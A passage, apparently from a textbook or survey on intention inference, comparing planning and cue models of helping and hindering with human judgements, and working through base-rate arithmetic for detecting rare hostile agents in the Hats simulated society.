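The cues worked slightly better for simple goals but often couldn't distinguish help from hindrance, because a push looks much the same in both cases and whether it helps depends on where the small agent wants to go. The cue model also transferred badly. After training on scenarios without a moving boulder, it correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of scenarios with one. By the end of the videos, the planning model and the participants rated the same goal most likely in 23 of the 24 scenarios. In the remaining scenario, both were almost evenly split between hindering and wanting the flower.

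People and the model disagreed more often early on. In one scenario, the large agent nudged the small one a single step towards the flower and then left for the tree. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping. In the model it was not strong evidence, because the small agent was almost there and a sensible helper would have saved its energy. People may count a friendly gesture as help even when it achieves little. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach, whereas a helper in their model acts only if it expects a real benefit.

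The experiment measured agreement with people, not accuracy about real intentions. It also concerned the large agent's relationship with the small agent, not with the viewers, whom neither agent took into account. Replacing the other agent's reward with the observer's accuracy could probably extend the approach to the actor's stance towards the observer. A positive ρ would then describe a cooperative actor, zero a neutral one and a negative value an adversarial one. The observer would have to model an actor who was modelling the observer, one more level of reasoning than the viewers needed here.

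### When few agents are hostile

If hostile agents are rare, even a good test for hostility will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are hostile, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It flags 9 hostile agents and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of those flagged are hostile. For half of them to be hostile, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

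A second test with the same error rates would raise the share to 77% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but they often won't be. A tourist flagged for wandering round an airport will probably be flagged by the second test for the same reason.

This base rate is also a sensible starting value for q if hostile agents are the only ones likely to mislead. With q = 0.01, the posterior for A after a step towards A is 0.794, barely below the naive observer's 0.8. Assuming that a stranger is neutral therefore does very little harm on average, but nearly all of that harm comes from the few hostile strangers, who matter most.

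*Detecting and Tracking Hostile Plans in the Hats World* (Galstyan, Mitra and Cohen, 2007) studies how to find hostile agents in a simulated society where most agents are harmless. The agents, called hats, travel to meetings and trade "capabilities". A hostile group tries to collect the capabilities it needs to destroy a landmark, and passes them through an elaborate series of meetings to hide its purpose.

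Their simplest recogniser uses only records of who meets whom. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to a meeting between two agents of the same kind, and 0.2 to one between a hostile and a harmless agent. Each meeting with a known hostile agent therefore multiplies the odds that the other agent is hostile by four. In a test with 20 agents, the observer already knew the identities of ten. Five of the other ten were hostile, and the recogniser identified all five.

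This problem was much easier than the one that motivated it, because half of the unknown agents were hostile. If an agent's initial probability of being hostile is 0.5, two meetings with known hostile agents raise it to 0.94. If it starts at 0.01, three meetings raise it to only 0.39, and a fourth is needed to pass 0.5. The exact calculation also becomes impossible with many agents, because each unknown agent doubles the number of possible combinations. Galstyan and colleagues describe a second model that also tracks which capabilities each agent wants and holds, but they report no test of it.

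Both models assume that the agents are neutral. Galstyan and colleagues leave out agents who behave innocently for a time to hide their intentions. A hostile agent who understood the recogniser could arrange extra meetings with harmless agents. If the observer knew those agents were harmless, each meeting would divide the odds that the agent was hostile by four.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the observer does next. In *The Hats Simulator* (Cohen and Morrison, 2004), which introduced this simulated society, the analyst's scores include the cost of gathering information and a penalty for falsely accusing harmless agents. In the example with 1,000 agents, accusing everyone the test flags means 5.5 false accusations for each hostile agent caught. That rate might be acceptable if the observer only watches the flagged agents more closely, but not if the observer arrests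 them.
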